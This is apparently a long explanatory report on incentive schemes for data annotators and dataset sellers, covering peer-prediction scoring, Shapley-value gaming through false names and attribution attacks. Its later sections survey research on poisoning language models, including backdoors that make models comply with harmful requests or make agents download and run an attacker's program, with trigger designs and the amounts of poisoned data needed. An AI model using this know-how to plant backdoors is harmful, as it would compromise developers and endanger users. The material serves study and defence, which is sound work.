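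The scoring worked on GPT-4 preferences despite the exception above because copiers were a minority. It mostly compared copiers with people, and a copier's answers had less in common with a person's than two people's answers had with each other. A buyer can't rely on the scoring if most annotators copy.

The new rule lost its advantage on preferences when copiers used weaker chatbots. With GPT-3.5, the older error-rate method ranked 96% of pairs correctly and the new rule 91%. The weaker models' preferences differed enough from people's that copiers already stood out. The same happens if every copier uses a different chatbot, because their answers no longer support each other. Conditioning is therefore most useful when many people copy from one good chatbot.

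The buyer can collect chatbot answers for only some of the items. With 15% of annotators copying, chatbot answers for half of the items were nearly always enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement. If the buyer doesn't know which chatbot people use, it can calculate the score separately for each likely chatbot and use the lowest score. This worked well when copiers chose between two models and the buyer had sampled both.

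Using such scores to decide who gets paid would still hurt many honest people. Suppose 15 of 100 annotators are cheats, a real annotator outscores a cheat 85% of the time, and the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that catches 12 of the 15 cheats would also wrongly flag about 23 of the 85 real annotators. Some honest people would be at greater risk than others. An honest person whose taste matches the chatbot's on nearly every item would score close to zero, like a copier. People who disagree with the majority would also score badly, as they do under ordinary subtraction.

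The researchers warn that the rule is meant for subjective questions, or for questions where human experts set the standard. If chatbots are much better than people at a task, the agreement that remains may consist of mistakes people share, and the buyer would be rewarding those mistakes.

### Scoring by a weak judge

Preference items have short answers that are easy to compare. To compare longer answers, a buyer needs a judge that can read them, and that judge may know less than the people it scores. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) studied this problem in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, using AI models in place of annotators.

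Their judge is a small language model that estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If the probability rises from 1% to 2%, for example, the score is ln(2), or about 0.69.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then tried to undo the damage by training it to prefer answers with high peer scores. Using a judge with only 135 million parameters, this recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on direct grades from a judge about 50 times as large. In separate tests, direct grading did worse than guessing at identifying deceptive answers when the models giving the answers were 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

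However, the weak judge's scores still depended on who else was answering. In one test with four participants and a judge of 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. A smaller judge was more reliable when most participants were deceptive, though not consistently. Average peer scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across topics in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities, which is discouraging for a buyer who wants to score essays or explanations of taste. The models also got their incentives through training, so the results are limited evidence of how people would respond to being paid this way.

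### Theorems and behaviour

People can respond to peer prediction without understanding it. In 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had used questionable research practices. More of them admitted it when a Bayesian truth serum rewarded honesty. The researchers hadn't explained the algorithm in detail, so the psychologists had to trust that honest answers would be rewarded. Annotators who do similar tasks for months can rely less on trust, because they can try different ways of answering and compare their earnings.

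Experience with a payment rule can make people more or less truthful. Weaver and Prelec found in 2013 that people became more truthful as they learned through repetition how a truth serum paid them, even without guidance. In the Halloween game, players learned through repetition to stop telling the truth. They stayed in the same small group and could see what the others had claimed, which made it easy to settle on one answer. A buyer can regroup annotators for each item and hide their answers from one another. Gao, Mao and colleagues proposed testing such regrouping, but it wouldn't stop people from independently choosing the same chatbot.

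How well peer prediction works may depend as much on the setting as on the payment rule. In *Paying for the Truth*, an experiment by Rigol and Roth, farmers in India reported on their neighbours, knowing that the reports would help decide who won cash prizes. This gave them a reason to lie that had nothing to do with saving effort. The researchers tested payments based on other farmers' reports and payments based on checking the facts later. Timko and colleagues count the study among those in which peer-based incentives reduced dishonesty. The candy players and the German walkers had no such reason to lie, so there was less dishonesty for an honesty payment to correct.

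Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, applied several rules to three million grades that students on online courses had given each other. This kind of simulation can show how much scores vary by luck and how much someone would gain by making an effort. But the students didn't know about the rules when they gave their grades, and neither did the annotators in Zhang's data, so neither study can show what people would do once their income depended on the score.

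A better test would randomly assign annotators to flat pay or pay based on conditioned correlated agreement for several weeks, leave them free to use chatbots, and check a sample of their work by another method. Until someone runs it, buyers have more reason to use peer scores to choose whose work to check than to set pay. An honest annotator with a low score would then have their work reviewed rather than lose a day's wages.

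## Paying for whole datasets: how contributors can inflate their value

Buyers of whole datasets can pay for measured value, which is how much a contributor's data improves a model. But most models learn from many contributors' data at once, so the buyer has to decide how much of the improvement to pay each contributor for.

### Dividing the improvement

Under the simplest rule, leave-one-out, the buyer removes one contributor's data, retrains the model and pays that contributor for the drop in performance. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) points out that this fails when two sellers have identical data. Removing either dataset doesn't lower performance, so both sellers earn nothing, however useful the data is.

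The Shapley value avoids this. If contributors join one at a time, each can be credited with the improvement they bring when they join. The Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible joining order. The economist Lloyd Shapley proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the payments add up to the total value, equal contributors earn equal amounts, a contributor who never adds anything earns nothing, and the payment for two tasks combined is the sum of the payments for each.

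Suppose a diagnostic model trained on X-rays from either hospital A or hospital C alone is worth $60,000 to the buyer. The two sets partly overlap, so a model trained on both is worth $90,000. Whichever hospital joins first adds $60,000 and the other adds $30,000, so each earns the average, $45,000.

Now a reseller, B, offers a copy of A's X-rays. The model is still worth $90,000, but there are three contributors and six possible orders.

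| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $60,000 | 0 | $30,000 |
| A, C, B | $60,000 | 0 | $30,000 |
| B, A, C | 0 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| B, C, A | 0 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| C, A, B | $30,000 | 0 | $60,000 |
| C, B, A | 0 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $25,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |

B earns $25,000 for data the buyer already had. A loses $20,000 and C loses $5,000.

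If the buyer knows that B's data is a copy, it can count only the orders in which the originals come first. A and C then earn $45,000 each and B earns nothing. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes such a rule to protect the original contributors. The rule depends on reliable records of who produced what, and a reseller has a reason to falsify them.

### The same data under several names

B may also be hospital A using a second name. A then earns $50,000 in total instead of $45,000, at C's expense. The table shows that A earns more as it adds names. It also shows A's total under the Banzhaf value, a related rule explained below.

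| Names A uses for the same data | A's total, Shapley | C's pay, Shapley | A's total, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| 3 | $52,500 | $37,500 | $33,750 |
| 10 | $57,273 | $32,727 | $879 |

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) found the same pattern with real models. Two parties supplied images of handwritten digits, and one of them also entered copies of its data as extra parties. As the number of copies grew, the copying party's combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell.

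The Banzhaf value averages the improvement a contributor makes to every possible group of the others, weighting each group equally. Most of these groups already contain one of A's copies, so another copy adds nothing to them. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) shows that the Banzhaf value removes the gain from copying, and proposes an adjusted Shapley value that does too. But Banzhaf payments don't add up to the model's full value. When A uses two names, they total $82,500. If the buyer scales them up to $90,000, A's total becomes about $49,000, and A again gains from using a second name.

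A contributor can also gain without copying anything, by splitting one dataset across several names. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. Suppose one batch of recordings is worth $60,000 to the buyer, any two are worth $90,000 and all three are worth $100,000. A seller with two batches earns $65,000 and a rival with one earns $35,000. If the larger seller registers each batch under a separate name, the buyer pays three apparently equal sellers $33,333 each, and the larger seller collects $66,667 in total. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises a seller's payment on average whenever the benefit of extra data shrinks in roughly this way, which is common in machine learning.

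Their remedy is to calculate a Shapley value for every item and pay each seller the total for their items. The larger seller then earns $66,667 whether it uses one name or two. But this doesn't stop copying, because hospital A could submit every X-ray twice under one name and collect $50,000.

Splitting data between several names pays much more when datasets are useful only in combination. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with two contributors whose data is worthless unless the buyer has both, like the two halves of a set of translations. Each earns half. If one of them divides their data between two names, there appear to be three essential contributors, each earning a third, so the one with two names collects two-thirds. With ten essential contributors, one who used ten names would earn more than five times what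 they would earn under one name.

Burnat and Davidson use the two-person example to prove that no payment rule can both pay every submitted name its exact Shapley value and make false names unprofitable, though a buyer would want both. The proof assumes that names cost nothing to create. If each one costs something, adding more eventually stops being worthwhile.

They also measured the gain in simulated markets with eight contributors. Using three names multiplied a contributor's pay by 1.60, and adding duplicates raised this to 1.74. Grouping near-identical items and valuing each group once cut the multiplier from 1.74 to 0.96. Splitting data across names without adding duplicates still paid 1.61 times the honest amount, because no two items looked alike. Only a version that was given the data's true ownership removed that gain. Looser grouping made things worse because it merged the data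 of unrelated contributors, and the splitter could claim a larger share of the merged groups.

The buyer therefore needs to know who is behind each name. The buyer can check this for a few hospitals with company registrations, but it is much harder for individuals because people openly trade accounts on annotation platforms.

Value-based pay does better against plain junk. In the same simulations, a contributor who submitted wrong labels earned only 0.57 times the honest amount.

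### Raising the score without better data

All these rules divide up a value that the buyer has already measured, and contributors can also game the measurement. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, list ways to do this for several common measures:

- If value depends on the number of items, a seller can duplicate them.
- Some buyers measure information gain, meaning how much the data reduces uncertainty about the model's settings. Duplicates and arbitrary extra points both increase it.
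- Others measure how varied the inputs are. A seller can add any varied points, useful or not. Neither this measure nor information gain takes the labels into account, so the labels can be wrong.
- If value depends on how far the data shifts the model from its starting point, a seller can submit many slightly altered copies to push it further.
- If the seller knows which test set the buyer will use, they can throw away everything that doesn't resemble it. The score goes up, but the buyer gets a narrower dataset.

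Sim and colleagues conclude that the score must depend on something the seller can't see. In their scheme, the buyer keeps a hidden test set and measures how much the seller's data raises the log probability the model assigns to the hidden results. This rewards honest forecasts, as the scoring rules in peer prediction do.

Suppose a seller has records of two patients who took a drug, and both improved. Without any data, a cautious model gives the next patient a 50% chance of improving. With the two records, it predicts 75%. If the seller submits each record three times, the model treats them as six patients and predicts 87.5%, but the seller still has evidence for only 75%. At a 75% chance of improvement, the original records score 0.13 on average, and the tripled ones score 0.07. The copies make the model overconfident, and a logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes heavily.

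The researchers combine this score with the Shapley value and prove that honesty is an equilibrium. They ran tests with three sellers on data such as heart disease records and power plant output. One seller tried several kinds of cheating while the others were honest. Submitting the true dataset earned more than withholding half of it, adding noise, tripling it or adding mislabelled synthetic data. But when the hidden test set was itself noisy, a seller who sent noisy or incomplete data sometimes scored higher, because a less certain model fitted the noisy results better.

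The proof covers Bayesian models, which express their uncertainty as probabilities and update them as data arrives. It assumes that everyone agrees on the model beforehand and that each seller submits only one dataset, so it doesn't cover sellers who submit more under false names. Large language models, as developers normally train them, are not Bayesian in this sense. Buyers of data for these models are more likely to measure accuracy, and Sim and colleagues warn that even a hidden accuracy test gives sellers no strict incentive to be honest. For example, a backdoor can change the model without changing its answers on the test.

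### Influence scores and large models

Calculating exact Shapley values for 20 contributors means finding the value of over a million possible groups, usually by training a model on each. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from far fewer groups. But Lee and colleagues note that language models produce meaningful results only with a lot of data, while Shapley values also depend on how well a model would do with very little.

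It takes less computation to train one model and estimate how strongly each training item influenced its answers. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a contributor could exploit this method. In the paper's scheme, the buyer picks the 100 most influential training items for each test question and pays a fixed amount for each item. Contributors send new data periodically, so a dishonest one can study the current model before the next round.

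One of their attacks works because unusual items tend to look influential. The attacker starts with a genuine image and its correct label, then makes tiny changes to the image until the current model is less sure of the label. The attacker only needs to be able to query the model. In a second attack, which requires more knowledge, the attacker trains imitations of the buyer's model and uses them to work out which changes will raise the influence score.

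The attackers usually supplied about 1% of the data, and their changes multiplied their pay by roughly two to six. Random changes of the same size made much less difference. The researchers also tried the first attack on a small language model trained on Shakespeare, where changing words in 20 of about 6,300 passages more than doubled the attacker's pay. All the models were small by current standards, so the size of the effect on a large model is uncertain.

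Other measures have similar weaknesses. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) shows that sellers can manipulate scores based on how much a model memorises their data. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) finds that when organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, one participant can persistently inflate its share of the credit through adjustments that look harmless.

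For generative AI, this research presents these payment schemes as proposals. Wang and colleagues mention promising but preliminary results from studies of compensating copyright holders this way. Lee and colleagues tested their rule on the image generator Stable Diffusion. None of these studies describes a developer that pays contributors to a large model according to measured influence or Shapley values.

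### Invented data

A hidden test set works only if the buyer already has some trustworthy data. For buyers who have none, *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020) proposes paying each seller according to how well their dataset predicts the other sellers' datasets. This extends peer prediction from single labels to whole datasets.

The score compares what the seller's data and the other sellers' data imply about the question the buyer wants to answer. For each possible answer, the buyer multiplies its probability according to the seller's data by its probability according to the other sellers' data, then divides by its probability before anyone supplied data. The buyer adds up the results for all possible answers and takes the logarithm of the total.

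Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working before any data is considered. If the seller's data and the others' data each, taken alone, raise that chance to 90%, the seller scores 0.49. If the others' data instead lowers it to 10%, the seller scores −1.02. A dataset that leaves the chance at 50% scores zero. When the other sellers are honest and have equally strong evidence, an honest seller averages 0.22. If the seller invents extra records to raise their 90% to 99%, the average falls to 0.20, because the added loss when the others disagree outweighs the added gain when they agree.

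As with single labels, a seller does best by being honest only if the others are honest too, and sellers who use the same chatbot can defeat the comparison. The scheme also assumes that sellers' identities are verified. Sim and colleagues point out that with only two sellers, both always get the same score, even if one has much more informative data.

When there is only one seller, the buyer has no other seller's data to compare with theirs. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) shows why this is a fundamental problem. In the paper's marketplace, a broker buys measurements to estimate an unknown average, such as the average level of a pollutant in a city. Everyone knows how widely the measurements should vary around the average, but not the average itself.

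The seller could pick an average, generate random numbers around it and submit them without measuring anything. The numbers would look exactly like honest measurements from a city where that was the true average. Any rule that paid an honest seller in that city would have to pay the dishonest seller the same amount, so no payment can deter the fraud. Since the other sellers might collect nothing, no useful rule can make honest collection the best choice whatever they do.

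Adding a second seller is enough to restore the incentive to collect real data. The broker asks the cheapest seller to collect all the measurements except one and the second-cheapest to collect the last one, then bases their pay partly on the gap between their two averages. If each expects the other to be honest, neither gains by inventing data. If the broker needs 1,000 measurements, which cost one seller $1 each and the other $3, the work costs $1,002, compared with $1,000 if the cheapest seller collected them all. The researchers prove that no scheme can earn the broker more in equilibrium, because the broker always loses at least the difference between the two sellers' costs per measurement, which is $2 here.

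However, a single check measurement makes pay very risky. The cheapest seller could take 100 real measurements and invent the other 899 around their average, which would widen the expected gap only slightly. To make taking all 999 the seller's best choice, a penalty proportional to the square of the gap has to be about $1 million for a gap of one standard deviation (the typical distance of a measurement from the average). Luck alone often produces a gap that large. The broker can add a fixed payment so that an honest seller breaks even on average, but few people would accept a gamble of that size for $999 of work. Asking the second seller for more measurements would reduce the risk but cost more.

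### Misstated costs

That marketplace assumes the broker knows what each measurement costs the sellers, but in practice buyers often have to ask. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) studies sellers whose data is genuine but who may lie about the cost of providing it. The buyer uses the stated costs to decide how much data to take from each seller.

If the buyer then pays each seller according to leave-one-out or the Shapley value, a seller can gain by overstating their cost. They will sell less data, but the buyer makes up some of the shortfall from other sellers, so the finished model gets only a little worse. The seller's payment therefore falls by less than they save by supplying less data. In a simulated market with three sellers, a seller with a true cost of 5 did best under the Shapley value by claiming 8.

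The researchers recommend a rule based on the economist Roger Myerson's work. In effect, the seller receives, for each unit of data, the highest cost they could have stated and still sold that unit. Suppose a buyer would take 100 recordings if the seller's stated cost is at most $5 each, 40 if it is between $5 and $8, and none above $8. A seller who states $4 sells all 100. The buyer would have taken 40 of them even at $8 and the other 60 only up to $5, so the seller receives 40 × $8 + 60 × $5, or $620.

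If the seller's true cost is $4 per recording, claiming $4 earns a profit of $220. Claiming $6 would mean selling 40 recordings for $320, a profit of only $160. Claiming $4.50 would change nothing, because the seller would still sell 100 recordings for the same $620. A seller whose true cost is $6 has no reason to understate it either, since claiming $6 earns a profit of $80 and claiming $4 earns $20.

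Fan and colleagues prove that this is the smallest payment that makes it best for sellers to state their true costs and ensures that no honest seller loses money. Calculating it can take a lot of computation, because the buyer has to work out how much data it would have taken if the seller had stated each higher cost. The buyer's benefit from the data also has to be public. If buyers can misstate that too, no rule can guarantee honesty, the best use of the data, a market that covers its own costs and nobody being left worse off all at once.

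A seller can be honest about costs and still send fake data. For example, a seller could truthfully say that a careful recording costs $4, collect the $620 and send 100 recordings that a computer generated for almost nothing. A hidden test set or a comparison with other sellers might detect this, but the Myerson payment can't, because it depends only on the costs sellers report.

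## Poisoning experiments: how little bad data does harm

Fake recordings cost the buyer money, but the person who sells them usually doesn't care what the model does afterwards. A poisoner wants to change how the model behaves, and may only need to slip a few bad items in among many good ones. Researchers have tried to find out how few by planting bad data in training sets and testing the resulting models.

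### 250 documents

Earlier experiments on web text assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models are safer, because they train on so much text that most attackers could not plant 0.1% of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, regardless of model size.

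The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models got more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 training runs.

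The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity (roughly, how unpredictable a text is), where an increase of 50 means noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200.

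The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it from the poisoning. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the trigger was meant to make it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When training continued on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had spread out the poisoned examples. They could not explain why the spacing affected the rate.

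Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may take more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that an attack survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

### Poisoned demonstrations

Most of the paid data goes into that later training. Souly and colleagues tested one part of it, fine-tuning, in which a model is trained to imitate example answers like the ones annotators write. They used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

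Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The poisoned share therefore ranged from as much as 9% to less than 0.1%. In a formula fitted to the results, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely rises. Training settings made more difference. With 1,000 examples in total, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90, depending on how strongly the model adjusted to each one.

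The aim of the other fine-tuning experiments was to make models comply with harmful requests. One version of Llama, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it was absent. GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn this behavior.

Clean training reduced the damage here too. Training on 100,000 clean examples after all the poisoned ones removed Llama's backdoor almost completely. For GPT-3.5's German backdoor, about 100 corrective examples cut the success rate to below 30%. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, by showing the model answering German questions in English. A developer who didn't know what to correct would have to hope that ordinary training covered it.

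Souly and colleagues mention contractors as a possible route for an attacker, because developers often get fine-tuning data from them. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning web pages. One person could conceivably do it, since someone who takes half an hour over each demonstration could write 90 in 45 hours.

### Agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor can survive a complete training process. They trained three models from scratch and turned them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the initial web text. The later stages, including demonstrations, preference data and reinforcement learning on computer tasks, were clean. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice, which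 is much more dangerous than producing gibberish.

With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, produced the command for 92.7% of the test requests that contained one kind of trigger, which could occur naturally in a user's request. A model with 1.7 billion parameters did so for 51.9% of them, and one with 0.6 billion for 13.1%. With a second kind of trigger, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, the largest model produced the command only 10.5% of the time. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

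In these percentages, a request counts as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. An agent could score 92.7% with only about an 8% chance of producing the command on each attempt. So the figure doesn't mean that the agent obeyed the trigger nine times out of ten, though even an 8% chance is alarming in a product that millions of people use.

The attack also took far more data than the gibberish did, with about 500,000 poisoned documents at the 0.1% rate. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents in a single run with the second kind of trigger, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 20% in a matching run at the 0.1% rate. So 250 documents is not enough for every attack. The number needed seems to depend on what the attacker wants the model to do and how much training comes afterwards.

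For a buyer of paid data, the study is indirect evidence, because its attacker publishes text on the web and the researchers assume that the privately collected data used later is safe. It does show that training on clean data can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, though it did in some of Souly and colleagues' tests.

### Poisoned preferences

An annotator who compares answers has less control than one who writes them. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator who wants a chatbot to comply with any harmful request that contains a trigger. They altered part of a dataset of about 42,500 existing comparisons, trained a reward model on the whole dataset, and used that model to train the chatbot.

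The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poison, the smaller of two versions identified the safer answer 73% of the time. After the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them), it did so only 42.5% of the time when the trigger was present, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. Its accuracy without the trigger didn't fall, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

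The chatbot was much harder to corrupt, and its backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can't choose which answers it learns from. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF resists poisoning because it has to work even though annotators often disagree.

Another early study, *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), tried to make a chatbot write longer answers, which cost more because many AI companies charge by length. It reversed a carefully selected 5% of the choices in a preference dataset. The poisoned chatbot's answer was longer than the clean one's for 73.1% of prompts, compared with 57.1% when the researchers picked the 5% at random from the comparisons that could serve this aim. The carefully selected reversals hardly affected the reward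 model's ability to recognise safe answers.

In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tried to make a chatbot praise or criticise a company or group by adding poisoned comparisons equal to between 1% and 5% of the original data. They counted 18 of 24 attacks as successes because the wanted opinion appeared in at least 10% of replies and became more common as training went on. In many of the attempts at praise, the chatbot praised the target in at least 95% of its replies, whatever the question, which a developer would surely notice.

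In this experiment, the poisoned data went into both the demonstrations and the reward model. When the researchers used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned chatbot's answers, it picked few with the planted opinions until most of the answers contained them. They recommend getting the demonstrations and the reward model's data from different sources, which a buyer could do by hiring different people for each.

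Newer training methods may offer less protection. Direct preference optimization has no reinforcement learning stage to weaken the poison. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough with this method. Replacing human judgments with automatic checks doesn't remove the risk either. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of bad data can plant a backdoor during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

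### Share or number

Suppose a full-time annotator compares 1,000 pairs of answers a week. In a dataset the size of Rando and Tramèr's, one person could supply the poisoned 5% in about two weeks. If the buyer collects a million comparisons, 5% is 50,000, which would take one person almost a year. But if the number of poisoned comparisons matters rather than their share, two weeks of work might be enough for the larger dataset too.

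Rando and Tramèr thought that the share of poisoned prompts mattered more than their number. At 3%, the attack failed after one round of training. It succeeded after two rounds, but the backdoor was weaker than after one round at 5%, even though the chatbot had been trained on more poisoned prompts in total, counting repeats. This is a weak test because the second round repeats the same poisoned examples, along with the clean ones. In their other tests, the dataset stayed the same size, so the share and the number rose together.

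Later work on preferences hasn't settled the question. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a 2025 theoretical analysis that found that an attacker who can only add comparisons may have to add many. According to a summary in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), the effect of poisoning in a benchmark called PoisonBench grows with the logarithm of the poisoned share. If so, each halving of the share reduces the effect by about the same amount, so doubling the clean data protects a buyer less than one might expect.

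More honest data may help only against attacks that don't use a trigger. Honest annotators almost never write the trigger, so even a large amount of their work does nothing to contradict what the model learns about it. An attacker who wants longer answers to every prompt has to outweigh thousands of honest choices, so adding more of them should help. This would fit the results for demonstrations, but someone would need to test it on preferences by keeping the number of poisoned comparisons fixed and adding clean ones.

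### Why random errors do less harm

Junk can do less damage than poison even when it makes up a much larger part of a dataset. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, 200 of them about one rare medicine, and annotators chose the safer answer in 180 of those 200. If 180 labels picked at random from the whole dataset are wrong, on average fewer than one of them will concern the medicine. A poisoner who reverses the 180 safe choices also changes only 0.18% of the labels, but leaves no safe choices about the medicine.

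Shi and colleagues compared the two cases directly. They reversed some of the labels in about 102,000 comparisons, choosing either random labels or the ones likely to harm safety most when reversed, and trained reward models on the results. The table gives the smaller model's scores on standard tests of safety and general chat.

| Labels reversed | Safety, random | Safety, chosen | Chat, random | Chat, chosen |
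|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |

Random errors had almost no effect on safety, while about 500 chosen ones lowered the safety score by nine points. At a rate of 5%, random errors did lower the chat score by about five points. A buyer would notice that drop on a general test but could miss the damage from the chosen errors, which barely changed the chat score. The experiment tested only the reward model, which Rando and Tramèr had found much easier to corrupt than the finished chatbot.

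Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use this difference to design a defence. For a simple class of models, they show that reversing a label always shifts the training signal by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The size of the shift is

β × (distance between the two answers)

where the distance is between the model's numerical descriptions of the answers, and β is a constant that controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. The shift also has a direction, so many random reversals partly cancel out, while chosen ones can all push the same way.

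The formula doesn't depend on which answer the annotator preferred. A buyer can therefore work out in advance which comparisons would do the most damage if someone had lied about them, then drop them or give them less weight, without having to identify the liar. This also drops or downweights some honest comparisons, probably including some of the most informative ones, and the buyer has to guess the largest number of labels an attacker could have reversed. Yang and colleagues prove limits on the remaining damage for their simple models, but have only preliminary results for more complicated ones.

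### How much random error training can take

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the effect of much higher error rates on training. They cite an estimate that between 19% and 37% of crowd workers' preferences are wrong when compared with a standard such as an expert's judgment. In their own experiments, they treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, added errors to them, and used the result to train a small model to summarise posts and hold conversations. They then counted how often its answers beat those of the same model before preference training.

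When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, and did harm only at 50%, when the labels contained no information.

These limits leave room for a lot of careless clicking, because someone who clicks at random is right half the time. If careful annotators are wrong on 20% of items, a third of the labels could be random clicks before the overall error rate reached 30%. The buyer would have wasted a third of the money, and the model would still have improved, but somewhat less than with careful labels alone.

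Real datasets seem to contain a similar amount of error. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to find labels that were probably wrong in two standard preference datasets, and reversed 25% of the labels in one and 20% in the other. Chatbots trained on the original labels still beat the version without preference training, though correcting the labels helped further.

Gao and colleagues used a small model that is now old, and newer methods may be more or less tolerant of wrong labels. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), ordinary direct preference optimization got worse quickly as the share of reversed labels rose, while methods designed for noisy labels held up better. The chance that a label was reversed in that study depended on features of the item, such as length.

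That is closer to how people take shortcuts. If annotators always pick the longer answer, or paste from the same chatbot, their errors push the model in one direction, as a poisoner's would. A buyer whose annotators share a shortcut should not be reassured by the tolerance that Gao and colleagues measured.

### Edited datasets and hired people

Nearly all of these researchers simulated attacks by editing or adding to a dataset. None of them paid real people to submit poisoned work through a buyer's quality checks. Rando and Tramèr explicitly assume there are no checks, and Shi and colleagues could search the whole dataset for the most damaging labels to reverse. An annotator sees only the items the platform assigns, and would probably have to poison more of them to do the same harm.

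A simple check such as majority voting could greatly reduce a poisoner's influence. Suppose three people judge every comparison, and honest annotators choose the safer answer 90% of the time. One poisoner among the three can change the result only when the other two disagree, which happens on 18% of items. This protection depends on the other two judging the same item independently. It would not help with written demonstrations, which usually have a single author.

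The thresholds in these experiments therefore describe how much poison has to reach the training set to do harm. Neither they nor the public reports of junk on annotation platforms show how much of it a working review process would stop. To measure this, a company could hire testers to submit harmless but deliberately wrong items under ordinary contracts, count how many its reviewers accept, and then remove those items from the data.

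## What pay can and cannot do against deliberate poisoning

Most payment rules, including those that Liu and colleagues analyse, are designed for annotators who want to save effort, not for malicious ones. There is a simple argument that such rules can't stop a poisoner. The poisoner's reward comes from outside the contract, perhaps from a rival company, and they need to corrupt only a few items. They can work honestly on the rest, which takes little effort, passes the golden questions and earns good peer scores, so they collect the bonus like everyone else.

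### How far the argument holds

The outside reward is the hardest part to check, because the public reports of junk on annotation platforms don't describe any paid contributor planting a backdoor. A government or a competitor might value a backdoor highly. Someone with a grudge over unpaid work might gain only some satisfaction, and fair treatment could remove that motive.

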